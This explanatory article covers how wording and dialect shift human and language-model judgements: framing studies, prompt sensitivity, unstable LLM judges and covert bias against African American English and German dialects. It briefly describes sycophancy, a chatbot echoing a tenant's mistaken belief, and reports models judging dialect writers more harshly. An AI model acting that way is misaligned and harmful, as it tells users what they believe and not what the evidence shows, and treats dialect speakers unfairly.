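# How wording and dialect affect AI outputs and human judgements, and whether changing the language can correct the bias

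## What counts as an effect of language, and when is it a bias?

The wording of a text can change how people respond to it even when the content stays the same. In experiments, more people accept a medical treatment when they read that 80% of patients survive for five years than when they read that 20% die within that time. Listeners can also form different opinions of a speaker's education or warmth when they hear the same passage in two accents or dialects. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can likewise give a different answer when a question is reworded or asked in another dialect.

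Psychologists, linguists and AI researchers have tried to remove the effects of wording and dialect through language-level debiasing, which includes rewriting the text, instructing or retraining a model or human rater to disregard form, and adjusting the ratings afterwards. Whether any of these methods works depends on what counts as a bias, and a difference in response is not enough to establish one.

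### Models, raters and judges

In the strict sense, a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given "In the morning, I enjoy", it assigns a high probability to "coffee", some to "sunshine" and almost none to "economic". *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, by Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, gives this example and explains how a program learns such probabilities. Developers hide words in existing text and train a neural network to fill the gaps, using far more text than people could label. The network learns the patterns in that text, including the writers' idioms and prejudices. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued "The man worked as" with "a car salesman" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute".

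Chat models usually get further training on human ratings. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer, and the developer then adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers also use LLM judges, which are language models that grade or compare texts in a person's place. If the raters or the judge favor formal grammar, the scores can reflect that preference.

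### From a difference to a bias

The response to a text with content c and wording w is f(c, w), which may be a score, a choice or an answer. A wording effect is a difference between f(c, w1) and f(c, w2). A person who has read one version already knows the content when reading the other, so experimenters usually give the two versions to different groups and compare averages. A model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so one answer to each version is weak evidence of a wording effect. A framing effect is a wording effect in which w1 and w2 are logically equivalent descriptions of a choice, each true exactly when the other is, but people choose differently depending on which they read.

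Rudolph and colleagues adopt the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account of bias as a "systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". On this account, a wording effect is a bias only if the wording is irrelevant to what the rater is judging. A teacher marking arithmetic is biased if they give more points to pupils who write "therefore" than to those who write "so". If the teacher is marking an essay for style, the same preference doesn't by itself show bias, because wording is what the teacher is judging.

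Even where the premise holds, the difference between two scores does not show what the right score is. If one version scores 6 and the other 8, the right score could be 6, 8 or another number, such as 3. This is one reason Rudolph and colleagues distrust the plain label "de-biasing", which suggests that one could recognise an unbiased state without first choosing a norm.

### The half-full glass

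The premise that wording is irrelevant long seemed too obvious to argue for when descriptions are logically equivalent. In 1986, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman held that equivalent descriptions should lead to identical decisions, a principle they called description invariance. Their best-known evidence that people violate it is a problem about a disease, in which people choose differently depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths.

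Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested the premise in 2003 with the phrases "half full" and "half empty". They asked people to describe a 4-ounce cup with water up to the 2-ounce line. *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), a Joyful Public Speaking blog post on the experiment, reports that 88% called the cup half full if it had been empty before, but only 31% did so if it had been full. The choice of phrase is therefore evidence of whether the cup started empty or full, and a listener who treated the two phrases alike would ignore that evidence. If a listener initially thinks the two starting states equally likely, then on hearing "half full" they should, by Bayes' rule, put the probability that the cup started empty at 0.88/(0.88 + 0.31), about 74%. On hearing "half empty", they should put the probability that it started full at 0.69/(0.69 + 0.12), about 85%.

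Listeners do seem to use the information in a speaker's choice of words. In an experiment described in Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality*, participants sat before one full glass and one empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and set out either a half-full cup or a half-empty cup. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to set out the glass that had been full, and questionnaires showed that they had no idea what the experiment was about. Holleman and Pander Maat repeated the task in Dutch in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components in Static and Dynamic Descriptions* (2021). They found that 84% of those asked for the empty glass chose the emptied one, while only 60% of those asked for the full glass chose the filled one. This is probably because "full" is the ordinary word for talking about glasses, so speakers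 use it in many circumstances and it reveals less. The 74% and 85% from Bayes' rule differ in the same direction.

The same argument applies beyond cups, to any fact C that matters to the listener. Suppose a speaker is choosing between two phrases, "A" and "B", and is more likely to say "A" when C is true than when it is false. The speaker is then less likely to say "B" when C is true, so hearing "A" raises the probability of C and hearing "B" lowers it. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. In one of their experiments, people rolled a die six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83% described the result in terms of black if the die had one black side, compared with 36% if it had five.

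Two logically equivalent statements, A and B, can give a listener different information, because the listener learns that somebody said "A", which is not equivalent to somebody having said "B". In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that many researchers missed this because they reasoned that whatever follows from A also follows from B. That is true of the statements themselves, but not of the fact that somebody said them. Sher and McKenzie therefore proposed a stricter test, under which two phrasings are information equivalent only if the listener can infer nothing that bears on the choice from which one the speaker picked.

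In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether such inferences produce framing effects by separating the inference from the phrase. Some students read that a basketball player "made 40%" of his shots, others that he "missed 60%", and they rated his value to a team at 4.93 and 3.42 out of 10. A second set of students read the same descriptions but guessed how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" guessed 42% on average, and those who read "missed" guessed the equivalent of making 49%. Each student in a third set received one of these guesses, along with the player's record stated both ways. They still valued him more highly if the guess came from someone who had read "made", by 5.50 to 4.46.

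Inference alone is therefore enough to create a framing effect. That effect was about half the usual size (0.40 standard deviations against 0.81), although the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the difference may come from association, since "made" sounds more pleasant than "missed". Sher and McKenzie acknowledge in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that nobody has shown that leakage explains the disease problem.

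People can also reason well from a phrase and still reach a false belief. Most framing experiments assign the wording at random, so it carries no information, even if it is sensible to look for some. Speakers can also mislead without knowing it. In *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018) showed Japanese participants a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass, then asked them to describe a picture of a second glass, filled halfway with water. Of those who had seen the nearly empty glass, 52% said "half full", compared with 33% of those who had seen the nearly full one. None of the participants whose choice fitted this pattern mentioned the first picture when explaining their choice.

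A case with more at stake is the sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which makes boys the standard of comparison. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 Americans a report that the two sexes do equally well, with either girls or boys as the standard, and asked who is naturally more skilled. Among those who did not say the comparison had swayed them, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% did when girls were. The better people were at picking up implications in a separate test, the more likely they were to favour whichever group was the standard, a conclusion that the report contradicted.

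Relying on a true inference may also count as bias. Rudolph and colleagues imagine Bob, who leaves Jan out of a basketball team because women are on average shorter than men. The generalisation is true and stable, but Jan may be tall or good at basketball. Most people would call the decision biased because it breaks a moral norm about treating individuals on their merits. The irrelevance premise can therefore hold either because the wording carries no information about the matter being judged or because it carries information that the judge ought not to use.

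### Dialects and the matched guise

Both senses apply to dialect. A language variety is any language, dialect or register, and the term implies no ranking among them. African American English (AAE), which some researchers call AAVE or AAL, is a variety that many Black Americans speak. Standard American English (SAE) is the variety that US schools and offices favour.

Sociolinguists hold that a dialect has its own rules, which an outsider can get wrong, though people often take it for the standard language with mistakes. In AAE, "she be working" means that she works regularly, while "she working" means that she is working right now. AAE speakers can drop "is" where SAE speakers can shorten it, as in "she's working". Nobody shortens "I know where she is" to "I know where she's", and AAE speakers keep the verb there too. In AAE, "she been married", with the stress on "been", means that she married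 long ago and is still married, but SAE speakers may well think the marriage is over. An editor who "corrects" it to "she has been married" changes c as well as w.

A typing error is some evidence of haste, but a rater who reads the grammar of "she be working" as carelessness is mistaken, because that grammar reflects where, and among whom, the writer learned to speak.

To find out whether people make such inferences, researchers have to separate the language variety from everything else about a speaker. Wallace Lambert and three colleagues devised the standard method, the matched guise, for a study of attitudes to English and French in Canada, published in 1960. Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* recounts that they had four bilingual men each record the same passage of philosophical prose in both languages, and used two more voices as fillers. Listeners believed they were rating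 ten different men. Since voice and content were the same in each pair, a difference between one man's two ratings could only come from the language. In the notation above, that difference is f(c, w1) − f(c, w2) with the speaker held fixed.

Researchers have since also used written guises, which suit language models because a model can read a passage in AAE and in SAE and judge its writer. Such a test reveals covert dialect bias when the dialect's features alone trigger the bias. Overt bias appears when the text names the dialect or the group.

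Soukup doubts that the deception is necessary. In a pilot in Oman, a young man recognised his own aunt in both recordings and still rated her as much less educated, though a little more likeable, when she spoke Baluchi instead of Arabic. That is only one listener, but it suggests that listeners react to the variety even when they know the speaker is the same. A deeper objection is that the method ties each variety to one kind of person, whereas real speakers switch between varieties. Bilinguals in Oman sometimes switch from Arabic to Baluchi to express contempt. For them the choice of variety conveys information, just as saying "half empty" does, so the two guises do not convey the same message.

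### Three standards for a correction

Anyone correcting a wording effect has to choose a standard for the corrected responses, such as accuracy, invariance or accommodation. Accuracy requires responses to match a fact outside the text, such as the correct sum or the patient's actual disease. Where such a fact exists, accuracy is the most demanding standard, because a judge who is right under every wording also gives the same verdict under every wording. Invariance requires only that equivalent inputs get the same output or score. It is popular because it can be tested without knowing the right answer, but a grader who gives every essay five out of ten fully satisfies it. Accommodation requires a reply to fit the user's own language variety or wishes.

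Invariance and accommodation can conflict. Suppose two tenants ask a chatbot how long a landlord may keep a deposit, one in AAE and one in SAE, and each would like an answer in the variety they used. Invariance, applied to the whole reply, requires the same text for both tenants, while accommodation requires a different text for each. For this question, the chatbot can resolve the conflict by keeping the number of days the same and varying the phrasing. This works less well if the tenants want help with a letter to the landlord, because the tone of the letter is part of what they are asking for. Some people who write in AAE would also prefer that letter in SAE, and their grammar does not reveal this preference.

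Accommodation can become sycophancy, in which a model shifts towards a user's stated view further than the user's evidence warrants. If one tenant adds "I'm pretty sure it's sixty days" and the chatbot then says sixty, it has matched its answer to the tenant's belief rather than to the evidence.

No outside fact can settle how formal a letter should be. A developer might find that raters prefer formal letters, retrain the model to write informal ones and announce that the bias is gone. If informality is just the developer's taste, this is preference substitution, in which one evaluator's taste replaces another's. Ratings would change whether the retraining removed a bias or substituted a preference, so the change alone cannot show which happened.

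## How much does rewording a question change a model's answer?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's answers change when the prompt, the text that a user or developer gives the model, is reworded. Researchers usually test it by keeping a set of questions fixed and changing the template, the standing instruction around each question, such as "Choose the correct option". They then measure how much the model's scores vary across templates.

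Early studies found very large differences in scores between prompts with the same meaning. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points. In 2024 Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. The choice of paraphrase changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) summarises both studies and one by Cao and colleagues, in which a Llama 2 model scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) reports a smaller effect, with rewritten instructions raising scores on three writing tasks by about 6%.

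### How scoring can exaggerate the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of the instability came from how researchers scored the answers. They gave seven models, including Gemma-2 and GPT-4o-mini, questions from six benchmarks (standard test sets) with 12 templates each, and scored most of the results in two ways.

Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates when scored with the older log-likelihood method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Guessing among four options would give 0.25. In log-likelihood scoring, researchers check which option the model gives the highest probability as the next piece of text and count that as its choice, without having the model write an answer. But if a chat model is about to write "The right answer is B", the probability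 of "B" as its next word is tiny and a poor guide to the answer it would have given. Some templates make such an opening more likely than others.

In the second method, the model wrote out its answer and an LLM judge compared it with the correct one. The standard deviation fell to 0.005, or half a percentage point, and the rankings became steadier. Hua and colleagues measured this steadiness with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open models, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so 0.50 still means considerable reordering.

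For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and rankings were as stable with it as with the judge. Stability seems to depend on the scorer accepting a correct answer in whatever form the model gives it.

The wording of the answer options can also distort a score. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four large open models on multiple-choice questions. Paraphrasing only the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points.

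A model's average accuracy can stay stable while many of its individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The figure was 48% on GPQA Diamond and 14% even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's overall accuracy hardly changed. A new template makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and these changes largely cancel out in the average. Chance probably doesn't explain the changes, because the researchers set the models to output the most probable word at every step, so the same prompt should produce the same answer each time.

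Sadrieh found the same pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from the interaction between phrasing and example, so a phrasing that helped with one example hurt with another. A single phrasing was rarely the best or worst throughout. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of how easily four open models give way to a user, likewise reports only moderate agreement across paraphrases, though the broad ranking held.

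Phrasing matters to anyone who asks a model a single question, such as a patient asking about a symptom, because the answer may depend on it. A company choosing between two models can rely on an average over thousands of questions.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rewording the prompts given to LLM judges. They collected prompts for six kinds of judging task and had another model write four paraphrases of each. For example, one prompt asks "Is the response understandable?" and a paraphrase asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, then judged the same texts using all five versions of each prompt, for a total of 825 experimental conditions across 12 datasets.

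To measure agreement between the versions they used kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If p is the observed share of matching verdicts and e is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose a model judges the same 100 replies under two versions of a prompt and answers yes to 50 of them each time. If the yeses fell at random, about 50 verdicts would match. If 70 match, that is 20 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 50 more. Kappa (κ) is 20 divided by 50, or 0.4. With 90 matches, κ is 0.8. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the model answers yes to 80 replies each time, chance alone would produce about 68 matches (64 shared yeses and 4 shared noes), so 80 matches give a κ of only 0.375.

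Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two sets of verdicts. In Subasic and colleagues' main results, it averaged 0.40 across the five versions of each prompt, though their text also gives an average of 0.24. When they ran identical prompts five times, it was 0.89. If yeses and noes were equally common, two versions of a prompt would agree on 70 replies in 100 at a kappa of 0.40, and two runs of the same prompt would agree on about 95 at 0.89.

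The researchers also gave the reworded instructions to ten freelance annotators, who reached 0.80. The group was small and rated only 650 items in total. The figure also depends on the statistic, as the same annotators reached 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Both numbers are well above the models' 0.40.

The paraphrases did not always mean quite the same thing. A reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge that answers yes to one question and no to the other may be following its instructions correctly. Paraphrases are often approximate. In Wahle's example, "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" mean the same only if the club was a nightclub. When Subasic and colleagues asked people whether pairs of their prompts called for the same task, the average rating was 76 out of 100. But the annotators worked from the same paraphrases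 as the models, so inexact paraphrasing can't easily explain the whole gap between models and people.

The 0.89 also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable next word. The main experiment used a temperature of almost zero. At a temperature of 0.7, agreement across five runs of an identical prompt was only 0.39. A developer who runs a judge at that setting would get about as much disagreement from repeating a question as the researchers got from rewording it.

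### Why factual answers are steadier than verdicts

*Flaw or Artifact?* reports that models are very stable, while *Prompt Lottery* reports that they are very unstable. They differ partly because the main figures in *Flaw or Artifact?* are averages, in which individual changes cancel out, while *Prompt Lottery* uses kappa, which counts each change. But *Flaw or Artifact?* also gives Fleiss' kappa for whether each answer was right, which allows a more direct comparison.

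| Study | What the model did | Fleiss' kappa across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Answered questions with a known answer | 0.67 to 0.79, depending on the benchmark |
| Subasic and colleagues | Graded whether the evidence supports an answer | 0.69 |
| Subasic and colleagues | Graded whether an answer is correct | 0.47 |
| Subasic and colleagues | Judged whether a reply is good, interesting, specific or understandable | 0.26 to 0.39 |
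| Subasic and colleagues | Graded open-ended replies from 1 to 10 | 0.28 |

Factual answers are fairly stable on this measure, and evaluative verdicts are much less stable. The size of the gap is uncertain because the tasks use different scales, and Fleiss' kappa treats a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale as a complete disagreement. Judgements of whether a reply is interesting or understandable were yes or no, so a fine scale cannot explain their low kappas, but the imbalance between yeses and noes might. In the yes/no tasks, the original prompt matched the most common verdict of the five versions 94.7% of the time, compared with 44% in the graded tasks.

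The gap probably arises because the model favours one answer more strongly on some questions than on others. At a temperature near zero, a judge model answers yes whenever yes is more probable than no. A paraphrase that lowers the log-odds of yes by 0.2 would reduce a probability of 0.95 to 0.94, leaving the verdict unchanged, but would reduce 0.52 to 0.47 and flip it. Questions about familiar facts are usually like the first case, while questions about whether a reply is interesting are often like the second. Answers to hard factual questions should then be unstable too, which fits the finding that whether the model answered correctly depended on the template for 48% of GPQA Diamond questions.

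Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) offer some support on a larger scale in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. They wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, had one model respond to all of them and had another score the responses from 1 to 100. Scores varied less across the variants of an instruction when its average score was higher, and the two measures shared 70% of their variance. This relationship is partly arithmetic, because an average close to 100 leaves little room for variation. Several of the variants also added typing errors, vagueness or irrelevant background, so the study tested more than wording.

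Rewording a judge's prompt can change how models are ranked even when the judge's verdicts are stable. Subasic and colleagues used reworded judge prompts to rank four models. The rankings changed most on factual questions, where models changed places in 43% of comparisons between prompts and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. In one set of open-ended conversations, no model changed places. The four models may have answered the factual questions about equally well, in which case small changes in score would be enough to reorder them.

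Unstable factual answers would be dangerous in medicine, and Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, warns that minor rewording can alter clinical advice. The study tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 exam questions. Between 98% and 99% of responses to the original questions were valid, compared with 93% to 95% after changes to sentence structure.

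These modest falls fit the view that factual answers are fairly stable, but they are weak evidence. The main results measure how many responses were valid, how well they followed the requested format and how closely they resembled a reference text, not how many diagnoses were correct. Alkaeed does give one example in which rewording a case changed a model's diagnosis from the correct lung disease to fluid in the lungs. One example does not show how often this happens, and the rewording may have changed the case itself, because the procedure could replace medical terms with related ones.

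### Moral choices

A check in Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, suggests that a model's choices in moral dilemmas don't depend heavily on wording, even though many such dilemmas have no agreed answer. The researchers asked models what to deal with first when a person or animal is in little danger and an object is about to be damaged. In one dilemma, rain starts falling on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. The researchers had one model paraphrase the dilemmas and two others screen the results, which left 262. They then compared the choices of four models from 2026 under the old and new wordings.

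The share of responses that put the living being first changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 percentage points, and all four 95% confidence intervals included zero. The intervals were fairly narrow for the smallest changes, but the interval for a model called Jev 1.13 ran from −22 to +10 points, so the test could have missed a large shift in that model.

These results are average rates, and the models' answers to individual dilemmas were much less stable. When Li and colleagues asked each of the original questions four times, three of the four models switched between the two choices on more than a third of the dilemmas. The check therefore suggests that paraphrasing does not consistently push these models towards the dog or the painting, but a user who rewords one dilemma may still get a different answer.

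Changing the content of the models' reasoning had a much larger effect in the same study. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the living being should take priority over property into the written reasoning of four models, the share of choices for the living being rose by 19 to 38 percentage points. When they neutralised similar sentences that three of the models had written themselves, the share fell by 10 to 15 points. Paraphrasing those sentences did not produce such a fall.

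Researchers have found bigger effects when they vary which outcome follows from doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues (2025, *PNAS*) used 13 pairs of scenarios to test for omission bias, a preference for inaction whatever its result, and found it stronger in language models than in people. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 218 pairs and eight models. In one pair, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to tell them to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should answer yes and then no, while someone who wants the deer to live should answer no and then yes. Answering no both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, and counts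 as omission bias.

The rate of double noes ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate (11% versus 49% for Llama 3.1). The average over all eight models was 30%, but Lee and colleagues had selected scenarios on which moral theories conflict. In a random sample of their scenarios, the average was about 17%.

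This is not a framing effect in the strict sense used here, because "the friend is waiting for your word" and "the friend will do it unless you stop them" are not logically equivalent. Someone reluctant to interfere could defend answering no to both on principle. The design also can't distinguish omission bias from a general tendency to say no, because inaction is always the "no" answer.

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral judgements changed when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models match people's moral judgements do not hold. If a researcher asks a model each dilemma in only one form, the measured match with people may depend on how the options were labelled.

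### What happens inside the model

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tested whether language models cluster prompts by meaning. In a small Llama model, the internal states for prompts with the same meaning started out close together and moved further apart from layer to layer. In image classifiers, the internal representations of pictures of the same kind of object mostly move closer together through the layers. If a language model did the same with prompts that share a meaning, one might expect it to answer them alike.

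They connect this distance to the answer with an approximation. Let h be the model's internal state after reading a prompt and let π be the probability of the correct next word. For two prompts whose states differ by Δh,

|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π‖ · ‖Δh‖, approximately.

The first factor on the right is how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in the state, and the second is the distance between the two states. The response weakened in later layers, but the distance grew enough for the product to rise overall. This allows the two prompts to lead to different answers, but the product is only an upper limit, so they may still lead to the same one. Liu and Chu therefore also set the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This is good evidence that the distance matters, although making the states identical also leaves the model little information for distinguishing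 the prompts. The approximation is reliable only when the two states are close.

Typing errors changed the model's internal state more than paraphrases did. This is probably because models read text in chunks of a few letters, and a misspelt word breaks into different chunks, while a paraphrase leaves most of the prompt intact.

Training a model on many phrasings of the same instruction is not a simple fix for its sensitivity to wording. Sadrieh compared how different phrasings of an instruction would change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For 57% of them, at least one phrasing would raise the value and another would lower it.

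### Newer models, and averaging over wordings

Liu and Chu's models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots. Evidence on whether larger models are less sensitive to wording is mixed. In *OMIT the Action*, larger models were less prone to omission bias. But Sadrieh reports that in Cao and colleagues' study, the standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher for the largest Llama 2 chat model (0.156) than for the smallest (0.133).

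GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o often disagreed when scoring summaries, and Subasic and colleagues argue from this that the problem persists in newer systems. But this measures agreement between models, and either model could still score consistently when the wording changes. Li and colleagues ran the most direct test on models from 2026, but they measured only average rates. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the large spreads from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to those models.

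A developer who needs a steadier judge can ask for each verdict in several wordings and combine the results. On three datasets with human ratings, scores from the original prompts correlated with the human scores at 0.42 to 0.49, and no paraphrase improved the correlation by more than 0.02. Averaging the scores from all five wordings raised it to 0.54 or 0.55. Accepting a verdict only when more than half of the wordings agreed on it raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63. This second method's advantage may be partly artificial because it excludes disputed cases. In the graded tasks, more than half of the wordings agreed only 59% of the time.

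Asking a question in five wordings takes five model calls per text instead of one. Subasic and colleagues reduced this to about two by training a small program to predict when the first verdict was likely to match the consensus. They did not test whether repeating one wording five times would have worked as well, so some of the improvement may come from repetition rather than from varying the wording.

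Averaging a model's answers over several wordings of a prompt removes only the errors that differ from one wording to the next. If a model used as a judge marks down African American English under every wording, its average score for that dialect will still be too low.

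## Do models judge people by the dialect they write in?

Language models tend to judge people who write in African American English (AAE) more harshly than people who write the same thing in Standard American English (SAE). Researchers have found this in models from GPT-2 to GPT-5, using lists of adjectives, job suggestions, imaginary trials and questions about hiring. The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers ask, and there is little evidence about decisions on real people.

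### The matched guise for models

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and two colleagues, 2024) introduces matched guise probing, which adapts the matched guise to language models. The method starts with a pair of tweets that have the same meaning. The AAE tweet might contain "they be feelin too real" and the SAE tweet "they feel too real". The researchers put the AAE tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be', and record the probability that the model gives to "lazy" as the next word. They then repeat this with the SAE tweet. Neither prompt mentions race or dialect, so a difference between the two probabilities is evidence of covert bias.

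For an adjective x and n pairs of tweets, the score is the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [ P(x | AAE tweet) / P(x | SAE tweet) ]

Suppose the probability of "lazy" is 0.004 after an AAE tweet and 0.002 after its SAE version. The log ratio is log(0.004/0.002) = log 2, or about 0.69. If a second pair has equal probabilities, it contributes 0 and the average falls to about 0.35. A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. The preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), includes a proof that the score does not depend on how likely the model is to use the adjective in general. The wording of the unfinished sentence can affect the probabilities, so the researchers used several versions of it.

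This method can reveal an association that a chat model would not state if asked. It can also pick up associations too weak to matter in practice. A model that gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% will rarely write the word, even if that is double the probability it gives the word for SAE.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations, and a set of unpaired tweets that differed in content as well as dialect. The unpaired tweets give less control, but they are closer to what an employer sees when reading two applicants' posts. The results were similar for both sets, so the researchers combined them.

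The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked the words that best described various ethnic groups. The five that GPT-4 associated most strongly with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt used the word "Black" and contained no dialect, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

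The models' covert associations most resembled the answers people gave in 1933, and were even less favourable. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that these associations are more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments. That comparison is loose, because people were describing a named group and the models were responding to tweets. People who read the same tweets might also have judged the writers more harshly than they would a named group.

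The researchers next replaced the adjectives with occupations. The models associated "professor", "economist" and "psychologist" least with AAE, and "cook", "soldier" and "guard" were among the jobs they associated with it most. Jobs with a stronger link to AAE had lower prestige on average, and the link accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige. For GPT-3.5 the figure was only 2% and not statistically significant, partly because that model strongly associated AAE with music and entertainment. The researchers could not run this analysis on GPT-4.

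In the imaginary trials, the defendant's only statement was a tweet unrelated to any crime. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants whose tweets were in AAE and 62.1% of those whose tweets were in SAE. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of AAE cases and 22.8% of SAE cases. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible outcomes, corrected them for the model's general preference for either word, and counted whichever was higher. The rates therefore do not show how often a model would write out a death sentence, and the differences between the dialects, 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points, are more informative.

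### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, which was trained on human ratings, with its predecessor GPT-3, which was not. They measured how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named the group, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, according to the preprint (the journal version gives the first figure as 0.22). When the prompt used the dialect without naming the group, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change.

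Their explanation is that people recognise overt racism and train models to avoid it, but few notice the covert kind. Common sets of training examples contained nothing that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE writers equally. A developer who tests a model only with prompts that name groups could conclude that training had removed the bias. The evidence comes from one pair of models. It shows that training failed to reduce covert bias, not that training increased it. The gap between overt and covert bias grew because the overt associations improved.

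### Do models simply dislike errors?

Hofmann and colleagues tested models on Appalachian English and artificially garbled text, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could explain the associations with AAE. They also tested eight features of AAE separately, including the "be" in "she be working" and the missing "is" in "she working". Each feature made the stereotypes stronger, and texts with more of these features had a larger effect.

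Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control for German in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. They took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The researchers then showed ten models both versions of a passage, attributed to "Writer A" and "Writer B", and asked the models to assign each of ten adjectives to one of the writers.

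The bias score adds the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype to the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite, then subtracts 1. If the dialect writer gets four adjectives meaning "uneducated" and one meaning "educated", and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 is the maximum. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated", although the dialect texts were encyclopaedia articles with the same content as the standard ones.

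For the control, Bui and colleagues altered about half the words in the standard German passages by changing letters or adding, removing or replacing words. On every trait except friendliness, all the models they report showed more bias against the dialect than against the garbled text. The difference was statistically significant for every model on "careless" and "rural", and for most models on the other traits. This is good evidence that the models were responding to more than errors, but it does not show exactly how much more, because the garbled text and the dialect may differ from standard German by different amounts.

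"Rural" also differs from the other traits because it may be partly accurate, since German dialects have more speakers outside the cities. A model that guesses that someone writing in Bavarian lives in the country may be using a true generalisation, like Bob in the basketball example. The guess would be harmless in a quiz about dialects, but not when deciding whom to hire for a job in Munich.

Bui and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions, such as which writer to send to a careers stall for psychiatrists and which to send to one for farmworkers. On questions about education, GPT-5 Mini made the stereotypical choice more than 95% of the time. The writers differed only in dialect and the model had to recommend something for each, so even a slight preference could produce the same choice nearly every time. The figure measures how consistent the preference was, but not how easily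 other information about the writers would have outweighed it.

Larger models were usually more biased. When Bui and colleagues compared two sizes of the same model on these decisions, using dialect text, the larger one showed more bias in all 22 comparisons where the difference was significant. Hofmann and colleagues had found the same pattern in English, where larger models processed AAE better but showed stronger covert stereotypes. Bui and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have learned more about the world, including what people think of dialects.

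### Dialect or informality?

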